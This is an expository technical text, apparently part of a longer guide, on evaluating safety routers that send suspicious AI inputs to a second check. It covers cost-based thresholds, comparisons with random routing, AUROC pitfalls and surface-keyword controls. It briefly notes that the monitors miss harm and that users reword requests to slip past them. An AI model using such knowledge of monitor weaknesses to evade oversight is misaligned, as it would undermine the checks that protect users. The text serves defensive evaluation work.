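So far, we have assumed that the second stage recognises every harmful message it receives. If it catches only a fraction s of them, the router recovers sR of the harm and random routing recovers sr. With s at 80%, routing the top two bands recovers 68% of the harm instead of 85%, and routing 5% of messages at random recovers 4% instead of 5%. The gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 64, but it still peaks at the same routed share. The router also still recovers 17 times as much harm as random routing.

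Both lines now end at 80%, because the second stage misses a fifth of the harm even if the operator routes every case. Comparing measured recovery with the old diagonal, which ends at 100%, would underrate the router. At high routed shares, the router would even seem worse than random routing because of harm that the second stage missed.

This scaling works only if the second stage catches the same fraction of harm everywhere in the ranking. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) gives an example where it apparently doesn't. The study is about which AI answers people should review when they have time for only 20%. In a test on public data with planted errors, random review left 80% of the wrong answers exposed, and ranking by the risk of error left 60.5%. Ranking by risk therefore reached 39.5% of them, almost twice as many as random review.

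A second measure, which seems to count the errors that remain after imperfect review, fell by 8.9% to 91.1% with random review and by 11.9% to 88.1% with ranking by risk. Ranking by risk therefore reduced it only 1.3 times as much as random review did. The ratio would have stayed close to 2 if reviewers had been equally good at fixing every kind of error. Another ranking also took into account how much a review could help with each answer and how much the answer mattered. It reached about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk did, but reduced the second measure by 28.4%, more than three times as much as random review. A safety router could have the same weakness if the harmful messages at the top of its list were ones that the second stage tends to miss.

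### Work saved over sampling

People who write systematic reviews of medical research have a similar sorting problem. They search databases for every study on a question, and then may have to read thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen relevant ones. Cohen, Hersh and colleagues (2006) trained a classifier to sort such articles for reviews of drug treatments. In *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification*, they judged it by a measure called work saved over sampling (WSS):

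WSS = (TN + FN)/N − (1 − R)

N is the number of documents, and TN and FN are the numbers of irrelevant and relevant documents that the classifier screens out, so nobody has to read them. (TN + FN)/N is therefore the unrouted share, 1 − r, and the formula becomes (1 − r) − (1 − R) = R − r, the same gap over random as before.

Reviewers usually fix the capture share instead, often at 95%, and ask how little they can read to reach it. *SWIFT-Review* (Howard, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical ranking that puts 95% of the relevant documents in the first 80% of the list. Reading in random order would take 95% of the list, so the ranking saves reading 15% of it.

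Because the random line has a slope of 1, its horizontal distance from the curve equals its vertical distance. In the message example, the top two bands capture 170 harmful messages with 5,000 checks. Random routing would capture 10 with as many checks and would need 85,000 to capture 170. The 80-point gap is therefore either 160 more harmful messages captured or 80,000 fewer checks.

Savings in practice have varied widely. Cohen and colleagues tested their classifier on 15 drug topics and found that it reduced the number of articles needing manual review for 11 of them, and by half or more for three of those. Twenty years later, in *High-Recall Biomedical Language Models for Radiation Oncology Evidence Synthesis*, Lin, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models on 4,916 records, 38 of them relevant. The best model had an average WSS of 97.8% at full recall, meaning it placed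 every relevant record in roughly the top 2% of the list. But the training and test records all came from the same collection, so the model may do less well on a new search.

WSS is hard to compare between collections because its maximum depends on the share of documents that are relevant, as *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) points out. At 95% recall, the maximum is about 0.9 if 5% of the documents are relevant, but only about half that if 50% are. This follows from the derivation above, in which the gap always contains the factor 1 − π. *An analysis of work saved over sampling* (Kusa, Lipani and colleagues, 2023) proposes normalising the measure and shows that the result equals the true negative rate, 1 − F, which is the share of irrelevant documents that nobody has to read.

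WSS also depends on the chosen recall level. In the message example, it is 75 points at a capture share of 95% and 80 points at 85%, and two classifiers can rank differently at different recall levels. *Performance of active learning models for screening prioritization in systematic reviews* adds that the acceptable level may depend on the research question. A reviewer also cannot know during screening that recall has reached 95%. *Prioritising references for systematic reviews with RobotAnalyst* notes that WSS can be computed only after someone has screened the whole collection. Systematic reviewers sometimes do that to test a tool, but the operator of a safety router has to rely on samples.

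## Pricing a routed case and choosing where to stop

At the smaller service, the third band needs 750 checks for each harmful message in it. Whether that is too many depends on the cost of a check and the harm it prevents, so the operator has to price both.

### What a routed case costs and who pays

The operator pays for the second stage's work, and this cost is easy to estimate when the reviewers are human. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* assumes that a moderator earns $20 and reads 100 tweets an hour, which comes to $0.20 a tweet, or $0.60 if three people read each one. If the second stage is a larger classifier, the operator pays only for computing time, which usually costs far less.

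Routing a case to a second check can make users wait longer and get worse answers. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) values delay by how much an organisation would pay to get each answer a second sooner. At $1 a minute, the paper's figure for medical note-taking, a two-second delay costs about three cents. A harmless user who gets a refusal or a weaker model's answer may lose much more, but the operator's bills don't include that loss.

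The effect on users' trust is even harder to measure. At first, users couldn't see when some of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced AI models, were applied. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives, but now considers this "the wrong tradeoff" and will show users every fallback. If users can't tell which answers a safeguard has affected, even a few false positives may make them doubt the rest.

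When reviewers are scarce, a routed case also delays other cases. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) measures this delay for social networks by the number of rule-breaking views a post is likely to generate while it waits. Suppose the smaller service's reviewers can make only 5,000 checks a day. If the operator routes the top two bands, the reviewers see 170 harmful messages. If the operator adds the third band and reviewers take messages in order of arrival, they get through a quarter of the queue and see only about 48. Sorting the queue by score would solve this, but reviewers would then never reach the third band.

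All these costs grow with the number of routed cases, but the cost of screening doesn't. Anthropic, for example, runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5, although only flagged requests go to another model. If screening costs a tenth of a cent per message, the smaller service pays $100 a day whether it routes 1% of messages or 50%. This fixed cost matters when the operator decides whether to have a router, but it doesn't affect where to put the threshold.

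### The stopping rule

Let c be the cost of routing one more case, H the loss from a harmful case that goes through, and s, as before, the share of harm that the second stage catches. If a case has probability p of being harmful, routing it costs c and prevents an average loss of psH. Routing is worthwhile when

psH > c, or p > c/(sH).

The operator works down the ranking and stops when the harm rate at the threshold falls to c/(sH). If a check costs $0.50 (c), the second stage catches 90% of harm (s) and a harmful message does $100 of damage (H), the break-even harm rate is 0.56%, or one harmful message in 180.

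This applies a general principle that Elkan (2001) sets out for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose the action with the lowest expected cost. It can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the same way, the operator should check messages that are 99% likely to be harmless. Elkan adds that costs can be measured in something other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as they are all in the same unit.

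Some costs, such as the cost of a worse answer, apply only to harmless cases. If every routed case costs a, and each harmless one costs a further b, routing is worthwhile when psH > a + (1 − p)b, so the break-even harm rate is (a + b)/(sH + b). With a at $0.20 and b at $0.30, this rate is 0.554%, compared with 0.556% under the simpler formula. The simpler formula is close enough unless a wrongly routed user loses an amount comparable to the harm.

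The p in the rule is the actual harm rate at the threshold, so an uncalibrated score can't be used as p. For classifiers that rank cases well but are badly calibrated, Elkan recommends finding the threshold from data, which here means labelling samples from narrow score bands.

The rule also assumes that s and H are the same for every case. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, proves that a threshold on calibrated error probabilities minimises the cost of routing between two language models, but only if the larger model is equally accurate on whichever queries it receives. If the second stage is weaker on some cases, or some cases do more harm, the operator should rank cases by psH instead of p.

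### Pricing the bands

The table applies these prices to the smaller service's 100,000 messages, with c = $0.50 and s = 0.9. The last row shows the result of routing 15,000 messages chosen at random from all traffic.

| Band | Messages | Cost of checks | Harmful messages recovered | Cost per harmful message recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $500 | 108 | $4.63 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $2,000 | 45 | $44 |
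| 3 | 15,000 | $7,500 | 18 | $417 |
| 4 | 30,000 | $15,000 | 6.3 | $2,381 |
| 5 | 50,000 | $25,000 | 2.7 | $9,259 |
| Random | 15,000 | $7,500 | 27 | $278 |

A band is worth routing if H is greater than the figure in the last column. If a harmful message does $100 of damage, the operator should stop after the second band, because adding the third would cost $7,500 and prevent $1,800 of damage.

If H is $500, the third band prevents $9,000 of damage for the same $7,500, so it is worth routing even though its marginal lift is only 0.67 and each recovered message costs more than the $278 under random routing. That $278 no longer applies at this point, because random checks of the remaining 95,000 messages would cost about $1,760 per harmful message recovered.

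If H is $10,000, the operator should route everything. That costs $50,000 a day and prevents $1.8 million of damage. This policy has a lift of exactly 1, so someone who looked only at lift would call it useless.

When marginal lift is 1, the marginal harm rate equals π. The operator should stop there only if c/(sH) also equals π, which here requires H to be $278. With a smaller H, the operator should stop before the advantage over random routing peaks, and with a larger H, after it. Near-random routing at the margin is a good reason to check the prices, but it isn't necessarily wasteful.

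Zellinger and Thomson reached a similar result for ordinary question answering. In their tests, a large model alone often did better than a cascade once a mistake cost as little as $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the large model alone at error prices up to $10,000. They attribute such differences to how well the first model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes.

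The decision about the fifth band is less certain than the table suggests. At an H of $10,000, routing the band is worth the cost if it contains three harmful messages but not if it contains two. To be 95% sure it contains fewer than three, reviewers would have to read about 31,600 of its 50,000 messages and find none harmful. An operator can spread that work over several days, but only if traffic stays much the same.

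### Averages and baselines

The average cost over all routed cases can make a wasteful policy look cheap. The top three bands together cost $10,000 and recover 171 harmful messages, or $58 each. At an H of $100, the policy has a net benefit, but dropping the third band would increase that benefit by $5,700 a day.

The average cost per case found can be far lower than the cost per extra case found by the last check. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, works through a medical example from a 1975 study by Neuhauser and Lewicki of a cheap stool test for colon cancer. At the time, the American Cancer Society recommended taking the test six times. In a population of 10,000 people, 72 of them with cancer, the first test finds 66 cases and the second another 5.5, if each test independently catches 11 cancers in 12. Six rounds cost an average of $2,441 per cancer found. But the sixth round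 costs $12,494 and finds about 0.0003 of a cancer, which works out to $47 million per cancer. The society later reduced the number of tests it recommended.

Costs also have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan gives the example of a loan dataset in which a bank's cost is 5 units for lending to someone who defaults, 1 unit for refusing someone who would have repaid, and zero for refusing someone who would have defaulted. Both refusals leave the bank with the same amount of money, so they should have the same cost.

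*LLM Performance Predictors* has a similar problem. The study prices a human review by the reviewer's time and wage, and a missed error by the customers the company is likely to lose. A review costs about 64% as much as a missed error. In one test with GPT-4o mini as the moderator, accepting all its verdicts cost $127. A simple uncertainty rule that sent 38% of cases to human reviewers cost $138, and a trained router that sent 16% cost $38.

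The trained router's reported cost is too low. The test contained 150 errors, so the $127 cost without routing implies about $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review. At that price, the trained router's 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The study's formula charges for each missed error and also subtracts the value of each error caught, while the $127 includes only the charge. Counting each error once raises the trained router's cost to about $120, slightly less than the cost without routing. The simple rule's reviews alone would cost more than $180, so it over-routes even more than the study reports.

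Comparing a router with routing every case and with routing none is a useful safeguard. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which tests ways of screening patients for opioid misuse, counts a classifier as useful only if it does better than both treating everyone and treating no one. The simple moderation rule does no better than routing no cases. In the message example, stopping after the second band does no better than routing every case if H is $10,000.

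### Putting a value on harm

Zellinger and Thomson show how to estimate H from lawsuits. They assume that malpractice payouts average $500,000, that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error. Multiplying the payout by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit gives $333 per wrong diagnosis. This figure is the doctor's loss and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, just as an estimate based on lost customers leaves out the harm to someone frightened by a threatening message. An operator who counts only its own losses will therefore route too few cases.

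The estimate of H often doesn't need to be precise. In the table, the decision is to stop after the second band for any H between $44 and $417. Zellinger and Thomson recommend working out the best choice for a range of prices, and find that it is often stable.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer H from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, an operator who routes the third band is setting H at $417 or more. If the same operator stops after the second band when screening for something worse, at least one of the thresholds is probably wrong.

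Harm can vary widely within one category. In the Twitter data used in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the early engagement with hate, and two-thirds received none in their first ten minutes. Reviewing enough tweets to find 80% of the hateful ones would cost an estimated 16.6% of Twitter's annual revenue. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets would cost 7.9%, because moderators could start with tweets that were likely to be hateful and already attracting attention.

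### When the loss could be catastrophic

For some harms, nobody knows H even roughly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates that if AI systems enabled many more science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year. If those losses come from the 0.5-percentage-point rise, one epidemic would cost about $24 trillion.

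But a router acts on single messages, and few dangerous requests lead to an attack. If one harmful answer in a million led to an epidemic, H would be $24 million, and routing would be worth its cost even if only one message in 43 million were harmful. If the chance were one in 100 billion, H would be $240, and the operator in the example should stop after the second band. Operators can't distinguish these two cases with the available data.

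This uncertainty favors a wide safety margin. The rule depends on the average value of H, which a small chance of a terrible outcome can dominate. A one-in-a-thousand chance that H is $24 million adds $24,000 to the average, enough to justify routing every band in the table. A margin that is too wide is also easier to correct than one that is too narrow, because a company can narrow it later, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier, but can't undo an epidemic.

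However, c and s change as the routed share grows, because users, reviewers and attention are limited. Sending a few requests to a weaker model affects users little, but sending all of them there removes any reason to offer the stronger one. Reviewers who read 50,000 messages to find three harmful ones may also stop reading carefully. If the extra work reduced the share of harmful messages they catch from 90% to 50%, checking everything would recover 100 harmful messages, while checking only the top two bands would recover 153.

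The money may also prevent more harm if spent elsewhere. Routing the fifth band costs $25,000 a day and recovers 2.7 harmful messages. Improving the second stage so that it catches 95% of harm instead of 90% would recover 9.5 more from the top three bands. If that improvement costs less than $25,000 a day and the messages are equally harmful, it is the better purchase at any value of H. Baker recommends this kind of comparison for medical tests, where people are reluctant to put a price on a life. A very large H can justify a wide margin, but it also raises the value of every other way of preventing the same harm.

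### When the routing signal costs more than it saves

So far we have treated screening as a small fixed cost, but some routing signals are expensive to compute. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies semantic entropy, which measures how much a small model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. A router that uses it must have the small model answer every query several times before deciding whether to call the large model.

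Suppose it generates k answers, and a large-model call costs γ times as much as one small-model answer. Counting in small-model answers, the router costs k + rγ per query, where r is the routed share. Always using the large model costs γ. The router is cheaper only if

k + rγ < γ, or γ > k/(1 − r).

With ten small-model answers per query, a router that sends on 10% of queries saves money only if the large model costs more than 11.1 times as much as the small one. If it sends on 30%, the large model has to cost more than 14.3 times as much. At a cost ratio of 12, roughly the size ratio of two models that Pishehvar and colleagues tested, the router saves money only if it sends on fewer than one query in six. At a ratio of 44, it can send on up to 77%. Counting the whole batch of small-model answers as one unit of cost, as the study's simpler formula does, makes this limit easy to miss.

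The condition covers only cost. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (Ahuja, 2026) adds a requirement for accuracy. In one example, the small model is right 60% of the time, the large one is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator accepts 2 percentage points more errors than the large model makes. The router would then have to send about 35% of queries to the large model if its signal were perfect, and about 94% if the signal were useless. If a large-model call costs 30 times as much as a small-model answer, the operator can afford between 2 and 20 small-model answers per query, depending on how good the signal is. On hardware the operator already owns, an extra small-model answer may cost almost nothing, in which case the limit disappears.

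*SATER* (2025) compares routers that sample several answers from the small model with routers that decide before the small model answers. Sampling was less cost-effective when the two models' prices were close. The study's own sampling methods became more cost-effective when the large model cost 25 times as much as the small one, and ordinary repeated sampling did so at 100 times.

Published savings sometimes leave out part of the signal's cost. Kotte reports that a router between two models, one about three times as expensive as the other, cut costs by 31%. The signal comes from the small model's answer, so that model has to run on every query, but the cost formula includes it only when its answer is the final one. The reported cost implies that about 53% of queries went to the large model. Adding the small model's cost on those queries reduces the saving to about 13%. Elbakoury and colleagues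 note a similar gap in another routing method, whose reported savings of up to 60% don't seem to account for the cost of the model that chooses among the sampled answers.

Most safety routers pass this test easily. A first stage that runs once per message has a k of 1, so at a routed share of 10% the second stage only has to cost 1.11 times as much as the first. Human review at $0.50 might cost thousands of times as much as a small-model answer, so an operator could afford many answers per message if they improved the ranking. The limit matters most when both stages are language models of similar size. If the signal then costs more than it saves, sending every message to the larger model is cheaper and also avoids the first stage's misses.

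## Testing a router against random routing and simple rules

The recovery curves and prices so far assume the operator knows how many harmful messages each band contains. A real test has only a sample, often with few harmful messages, so a router may beat random routing by luck. Even if its advantage is real, the router may be unnecessary because a keyword list would have picked out the same messages for free.

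### Drawing random selections of the same size

The test needs a set of labelled cases and a record of what the second stage does with each of them, including the ones the router would let through. If the operator runs the second stage once on every labelled case and stores the results, any routing policy can be replayed later without new checks. The steps are then:

1. Fix the routed share, say 5%, before looking at any results.
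2. Count the harm that the router recovers at that share.
3. Draw several thousand random selections of the same number of cases, and count the harm that each one recovers.
4. Work out what fraction of the random selections did at least as well as the router.
5. Calculate an interval for the router's advantage by resampling. This means drawing a new test set of the same size from the labelled cases, with repeats allowed, recalculating the advantage, doing this thousands of times and keeping the middle 95% of the results.

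If the labels come from band sampling, the resampling has to take place within each band, and each case keeps its weight.

A router has to be compared with random routing that sends on the same number of cases, because sending more cases to a better model improves results even when they are chosen at random. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) tests routing between a smaller and a larger language model. With random routing, 63.5% of answers were correct when a quarter of the questions went to the larger model, and 65.4% were correct when half did.

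Suppose a test set contains 10,000 messages, 20 of them harmful, and the router sends on 500. It catches 3 harmful messages, while random routing would catch 1 on average, so its lift is 3. Each harmful message has a 5% chance of being in a random selection. Subtracting the chances of catching none, one and two from 1 gives the chance of catching three or more:

1 − 0.95^20 − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 − 190 × 0.05² × 0.95^18 ≈ 0.075.

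Random routing would therefore do this well about 7.5% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the test does not establish that the router beats random routing, let alone that it is three times as good. The 95% interval for the router's capture share runs from about 3% to 38%, or a lift between 0.6 and 7.6. The router may be worse than random routing or much better, so this result is not evidence that it is near-random either.

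Catching one more harmful message would have changed the verdict, because random routing would catch four or more only 1.6% of the time. But a router with a true lift of 3 would catch four or more of the 20 in only about 35% of such tests. With 100 harmful messages in the test set, the same router would need to catch ten to pass, and would do so about 94% of the time. The number of harmful cases limits the test, and adding thousands of harmless ones barely helps.

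Pishehvar and colleagues found that routing by semantic entropy, which measures how much a small model's answers to one question disagree, easily beat random routing on 250 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The small model alone was right on 37.2% of the problems and the large model alone on 48.4%. When entropy chose which 56% of problems to send to the large model, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with an average of 43.5% over 20 random selections of the same size. This 9.3-point gap is the largest among the routed shares they list, and they give no uncertainty interval for it. However, their figures imply a standard deviation of only about 1.7 points across random selections of this size, so a lucky selection is not a plausible explanation.

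### Shuffling the scores

An operator can also get a random comparison by shuffling the scores among the cases and leaving everything else unchanged. If the share of cases routed is fixed, this is the same as picking cases at random. Shuffling is more useful when the operator repeats the whole procedure with the shuffled scores, including the choice of classifier and threshold. Shuffled scores contain no information about harm, so any gain that remains comes from searching over classifiers and thresholds.

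Suppose a team tries five worthless classifiers on the test set with 20 harmful messages and reports the best one. The chance that at least one reaches a lift of 3 is about 32%, compared with 7.5% for a single classifier.

In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) measured how much a search over thresholds adds to a router's score. They used 495 claims that human annotators had marked as supported or unsupported by a document. A cheap model called Jev judged each claim and gave a probability, and the router sent the least certain claims to GPT-6 Astra, a model that cost 187 times as much. They scored the router on balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. The router scored 75.8% with the threshold that looked best on all 495 claims, but 74.1% when they chose the threshold on part of the data and tested it on the rest, so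 1.7 points came from fitting the threshold to the test data. The best threshold also depended on which claims the search used, and it usually sent either 17% or 65% of claims to Astra.

The comparison with random routing was even less favorable. Sending on the least certain 31% of claims scored 74.0%, while sending on a random 31% scored 73.4%, with most random draws between 71.1% and 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra alone scored 73.8% at three times the cost. The saving therefore came from sending fewer claims to the expensive model, and choosing them at random would have saved as much. The router beat the random average at all six shares tested, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but it scored above the range of the random draws only at 17%, the share the threshold search had picked.

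Accuracy can hide the error that matters most for safety, which here is approving an unsupported claim. Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims, GPT-6 Astra approved 14.1%, and the router, with its threshold chosen on separate data, approved 19.2%. The study doesn't report this rate for random routing, but it would be about 20.5%, because sending on a random 29.9% of claims, the same share the router sent on, would close 29.9% of the gap between the two models. The router therefore approved two or three fewer of the 198 unsupported claims than random routing would have.

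### What AUROC measures and what it hides

Many studies summarise a routing signal by its AUROC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the GSM8K problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for finding the small model's mistakes.

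A router with a fair AUROC can still be useless at the threshold in use. Suppose a router spreads all the harmful messages evenly between the top 10% and the top 50% of its list. On average, a harmful message outscores about 70% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.70. But an operator who routes the top 5% catches none of the harm, while routing 5% at random would catch about 5% of it. A second router puts 30% of the harmful messages in the top 1% and scatters the rest over the bottom 70%. Its AUROC is only 0.54, but when the operator routes the top 1%, it catches 30 times as much harm as random routing would, a lift of 30.

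Something like this happened in *TRUST* (2026), a study of AI that clears mammograms so that no radiologist needs to read them. On one dataset, the model with the lowest AUROC of the five tested could clear the largest share of scans at both recall targets. A high AUROC can also come with a poor threshold. Pishehvar and colleagues tested a second signal on GSM8K at its default threshold. Its decisions about whether to send a problem on were correct for 73% of problems. Never sending any on would have been correct for 80%, even though the signal's AUROC was above 0.5.

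For this reason, some safety studies report results at the thresholds an operator might use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which tests detectors for hidden instructions in text given to a chatbot, lists the share of attacks each detector catches when it flags 1%, 5% and 10% of harmless prompts. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recommends this kind of reporting for classifiers that must keep false alarms very low, and adds that ROC curves can look too good when harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. When harm is rare, these false positive rates nearly equal the routed shares, so an operator can estimate the lift by dividing the share caught by the share flagged.

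Anyone reporting an AUROC also needs to state what the signal is supposed to find. Entropy's AUROC of 0.871 is for finding problems the small model gets wrong. It was 0.734 for finding problems the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right, which are the ones worth sending on. Jev's probability had an AUROC of 0.868 for separating supported claims from unsupported ones, but only 0.722 for finding Jev's own mistakes.

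Small samples affect AUROC as much as they affect lift. In a pilot with 15 arithmetic questions, Pishehvar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.857 for the small model's stated confidence. With 96 questions it was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Entropy's AUROC changed by 0.04 when they regenerated the small model's answers to the same 96 questions. AUROC can also depend on how the data is split. In *False Floors* (2026), a study of safety routers, changing the split moved one router's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.86.

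### Rules that use only topic or surface features

A router may beat random routing because it relies on an obvious feature of the text. As a control, evaluators can build the simplest rule that uses only that feature, route the same share of cases with it, and measure how much better the router performs than the rule.

Pishehvar and colleagues first tested entropy on arithmetic questions they generated, and got AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. They then tried multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which got AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830. A short text search can find both numbers in the question, so this rule did about as well as entropy without running any model. Entropy required ten answers from the small model for each question.

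The 0.867 from the arithmetic questions is almost the same as the 0.871 from GSM8K, so the two scores alone don't reveal the problem. On GSM8K, however, the corresponding control, which ranked problems by the number of calculation steps in the official solution, had an AUROC of only 0.649. Entropy did much better, even though the control used information no router could have in advance. A second sample of 150 GSM8K problems gave almost the same result.

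Their other signal, retrieval, finds the most similar past questions and checks whether the large model answered them correctly. On the arithmetic questions, it predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908. Before trying it on GSM8K, they measured how well the difficulty of a question's nearest neighbours predicted its own. The rank correlation was 0.98 on the arithmetic set, so retrieval there was in effect only looking up difficulty. On GSM8K, where the wording doesn't reveal difficulty, the correlation was 0.23, so they expected retrieval to fail. Its AUROC there was 0.518. The test had only 100 problems, and they had not kept the data needed to compute a confidence interval, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the drop from 0.908.

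A router can also rely on a question's topic, as it can on digit counts. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested routers that are meant to send hard questions to a strong model and easy ones to a weak model. It defined simple questions as those the weak model answers as well as the strong one, such as multiplying 61 by 18. Three open-source routers sent at least 98% of the simple maths questions and 92% of the simple coding questions to the strong model. Changing one router's threshold switched it from sending all the maths questions in a standard benchmark to the strong model to sending none. When the researchers added maths or coding keywords to questions on other topics, 98% of the routing decisions flipped on average. Two commercial routers from Amazon sent only about 30% of the simple coding questions to the stronger model, but still sent it most of the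 simple maths questions.

These results are consistent with routers that react to topic instead of difficulty. The study's random baseline is not much help here, because it sends about half of the questions to the strong model regardless of the share the router sends. A stricter test would mix easy and hard questions on each topic and shuffle the router's scores within each topic. Shuffling keeps what the router gains from recognising the topic and removes the rest. If the router does no worse with shuffled scores, a rule such as "send all maths questions" would work as well as the router. An operator whose safety router covers several subjects can run the same test on, for example, biology and chemistry messages.

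### Always using the second stage, and routing perfectly

Two other comparisons show the limits of what a router can do. One is with the fixed policies of routing every case or none, and the other is with a perfect router that knows the correct labels. The operator can calculate all of these scores from the stored results.

When the second stage is a larger, stronger model that answers questions, a perfect router can be more accurate than always using that model only because it keeps the small model's answer when the small model is right and the large one is wrong. This happened on 8.8% of the GSM8K problems, so perfect routing would be right 57.2% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone. Routing by semantic entropy reached 52.8%, half of the possible gain. With ten small-model answers per problem, however, the router cost 39% more than always using the large model. With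 five, entropy's AUROC was about the same, and the router could match or beat the large model's accuracy for slightly less money.

On the arithmetic questions, a perfect router would have gained only 2.1 percentage points over the large model. In a pilot on PopQA, a benchmark of questions about obscure facts, the small model was never right where the large one was wrong, so no router could have been more accurate than the large model alone. Both models were wrong on 72% of the questions. Calculating the perfect router's score first would have shown that neither benchmark could test a routing signal well.

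A router that only matches the large model may still be worth using if it costs less, but it also has to beat the other fixed policies, and routers often don't. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compared four open-source routers on four benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, always using one particular model did at least as well as every router.

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, which tests two of the company's own routers, reports a similar result. The simpler router scores a prompt's complexity from features such as code and words that signal reasoning, then uses the score to pick one of three Gemini models. On 100 training prompts, the score had an AUROC of 0.524 for finding prompts on which the cheap model's answer was worse than the best model's. On chat prompts the AUROC was 0.420, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. No threshold did better than assuming the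 cheap model was always good enough.

On 300 new prompts, an AI judge compared each router's answers with those of the best model. A score of 50% means the answers were equally good. The complexity router scored 41.5%. A control that sent the same number of prompts to each model, but chose them at random, scored 39.2%. The interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 4.8 points, so the test doesn't show that the complexity router is better than random assignment. Using the cheap model for everything scored 43.7% and cost $0.25 instead of $3.89.

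LiteLLM's other router, which matches prompts to labelled examples by meaning, scored 46.8% at the same cost as the complexity router. LiteLLM concludes that this router's decisions add value because it beat the shuffled control by 7.7 points. But that control copies the complexity router's mix of models, which relied heavily on a middle model that did worse than the cheap one. The meaning-based router sent 38% of prompts to the best model. If the rest went to the cheap one, as the reported costs suggest most did, randomly assigning prompts in the same proportions would score about 46.1%. The router's decisions would then add 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. A router should be tested against a shuffled version of its own decisions, because another router may use a worse mix of models.

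### Weak and strong first stages

How many cases a router has to send on depends largely on how good the first stage is. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) studied AI models that judge which of two answers is better. A cheap judge decides every comparison, and the ones it is least sure of go to Claude Opus 5.5. Subramanian set each routing threshold on 30% of the data and tested it on the rest.

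When the first stage was a small, weak model called Kev-4B, the router beat random routing by 1.5 to 5 points at the same share of comparisons sent on. On LLMBar, a benchmark for judging whether answers follow instructions, the combined system came within a point of Opus, but it sent Opus 80% of the comparisons. At that share, random routing sends on 80% of Kev-4B's mistakes, and even a perfect router could send on only 1.25 times as many. Most of the combined system's accuracy came from using Opus for so many of the comparisons.

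With a later version of Jev as the first stage, sending 10% of the LLMBar comparisons to Opus gave 90.7% correct verdicts, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone. Jev alone is right on 87.4% of the full benchmark, so sending a random 10% would have given about 87.8%. The router's lead of roughly 3 points over random routing amounts to eight or nine comparisons out of about 290, so the result is encouraging but imprecise. Jev was better than Kev-4B at judging and at detecting its own mistakes. Across five benchmarks, its AUROC for detecting them was 0.71 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.81 for Kev-4B.

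A strong first stage didn't always allow a low routed share. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can spot the correct answer to hard questions, the same procedure sent on 60% of Jev's comparisons and still scored 2 points below Opus. On a third benchmark, the threshold chosen for Jev sent nothing on. On a fourth, Kev-4B alone did as well as the stronger judge available there, GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning, so the best policy was to send nothing on.

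### From wrong answers to harmful messages

These experiments measure whether answers or verdicts are correct, not whether messages are harmful. Safety routers can be tested with the same procedure, but we can't expect gains of the same size, partly because mistakes are common in these tests and harm is rare. The small model got 157 of the 250 GSM8K problems wrong. At the smaller service's harm rate of 0.2%, a random sample would need about 78,500 messages to include 157 harmful ones, so a safety test usually needs enriched samples and weights. Catching rare harm also barely changes overall accuracy, so a gain of a few points in accuracy has no direct equivalent in a safety test.

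A tie with a simple rule also means something different in safety than in maths, because people who want dangerous answers try to get past the router and can easily avoid a list of keywords. A classifier that only ties with such a list on past messages may still be the better choice, but the operator needs to test both on reworded requests to find out.

Two studies have applied the surface-rule control to harm, both using probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones, with over 98% accuracy. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate on the same data. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process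 (a running program).

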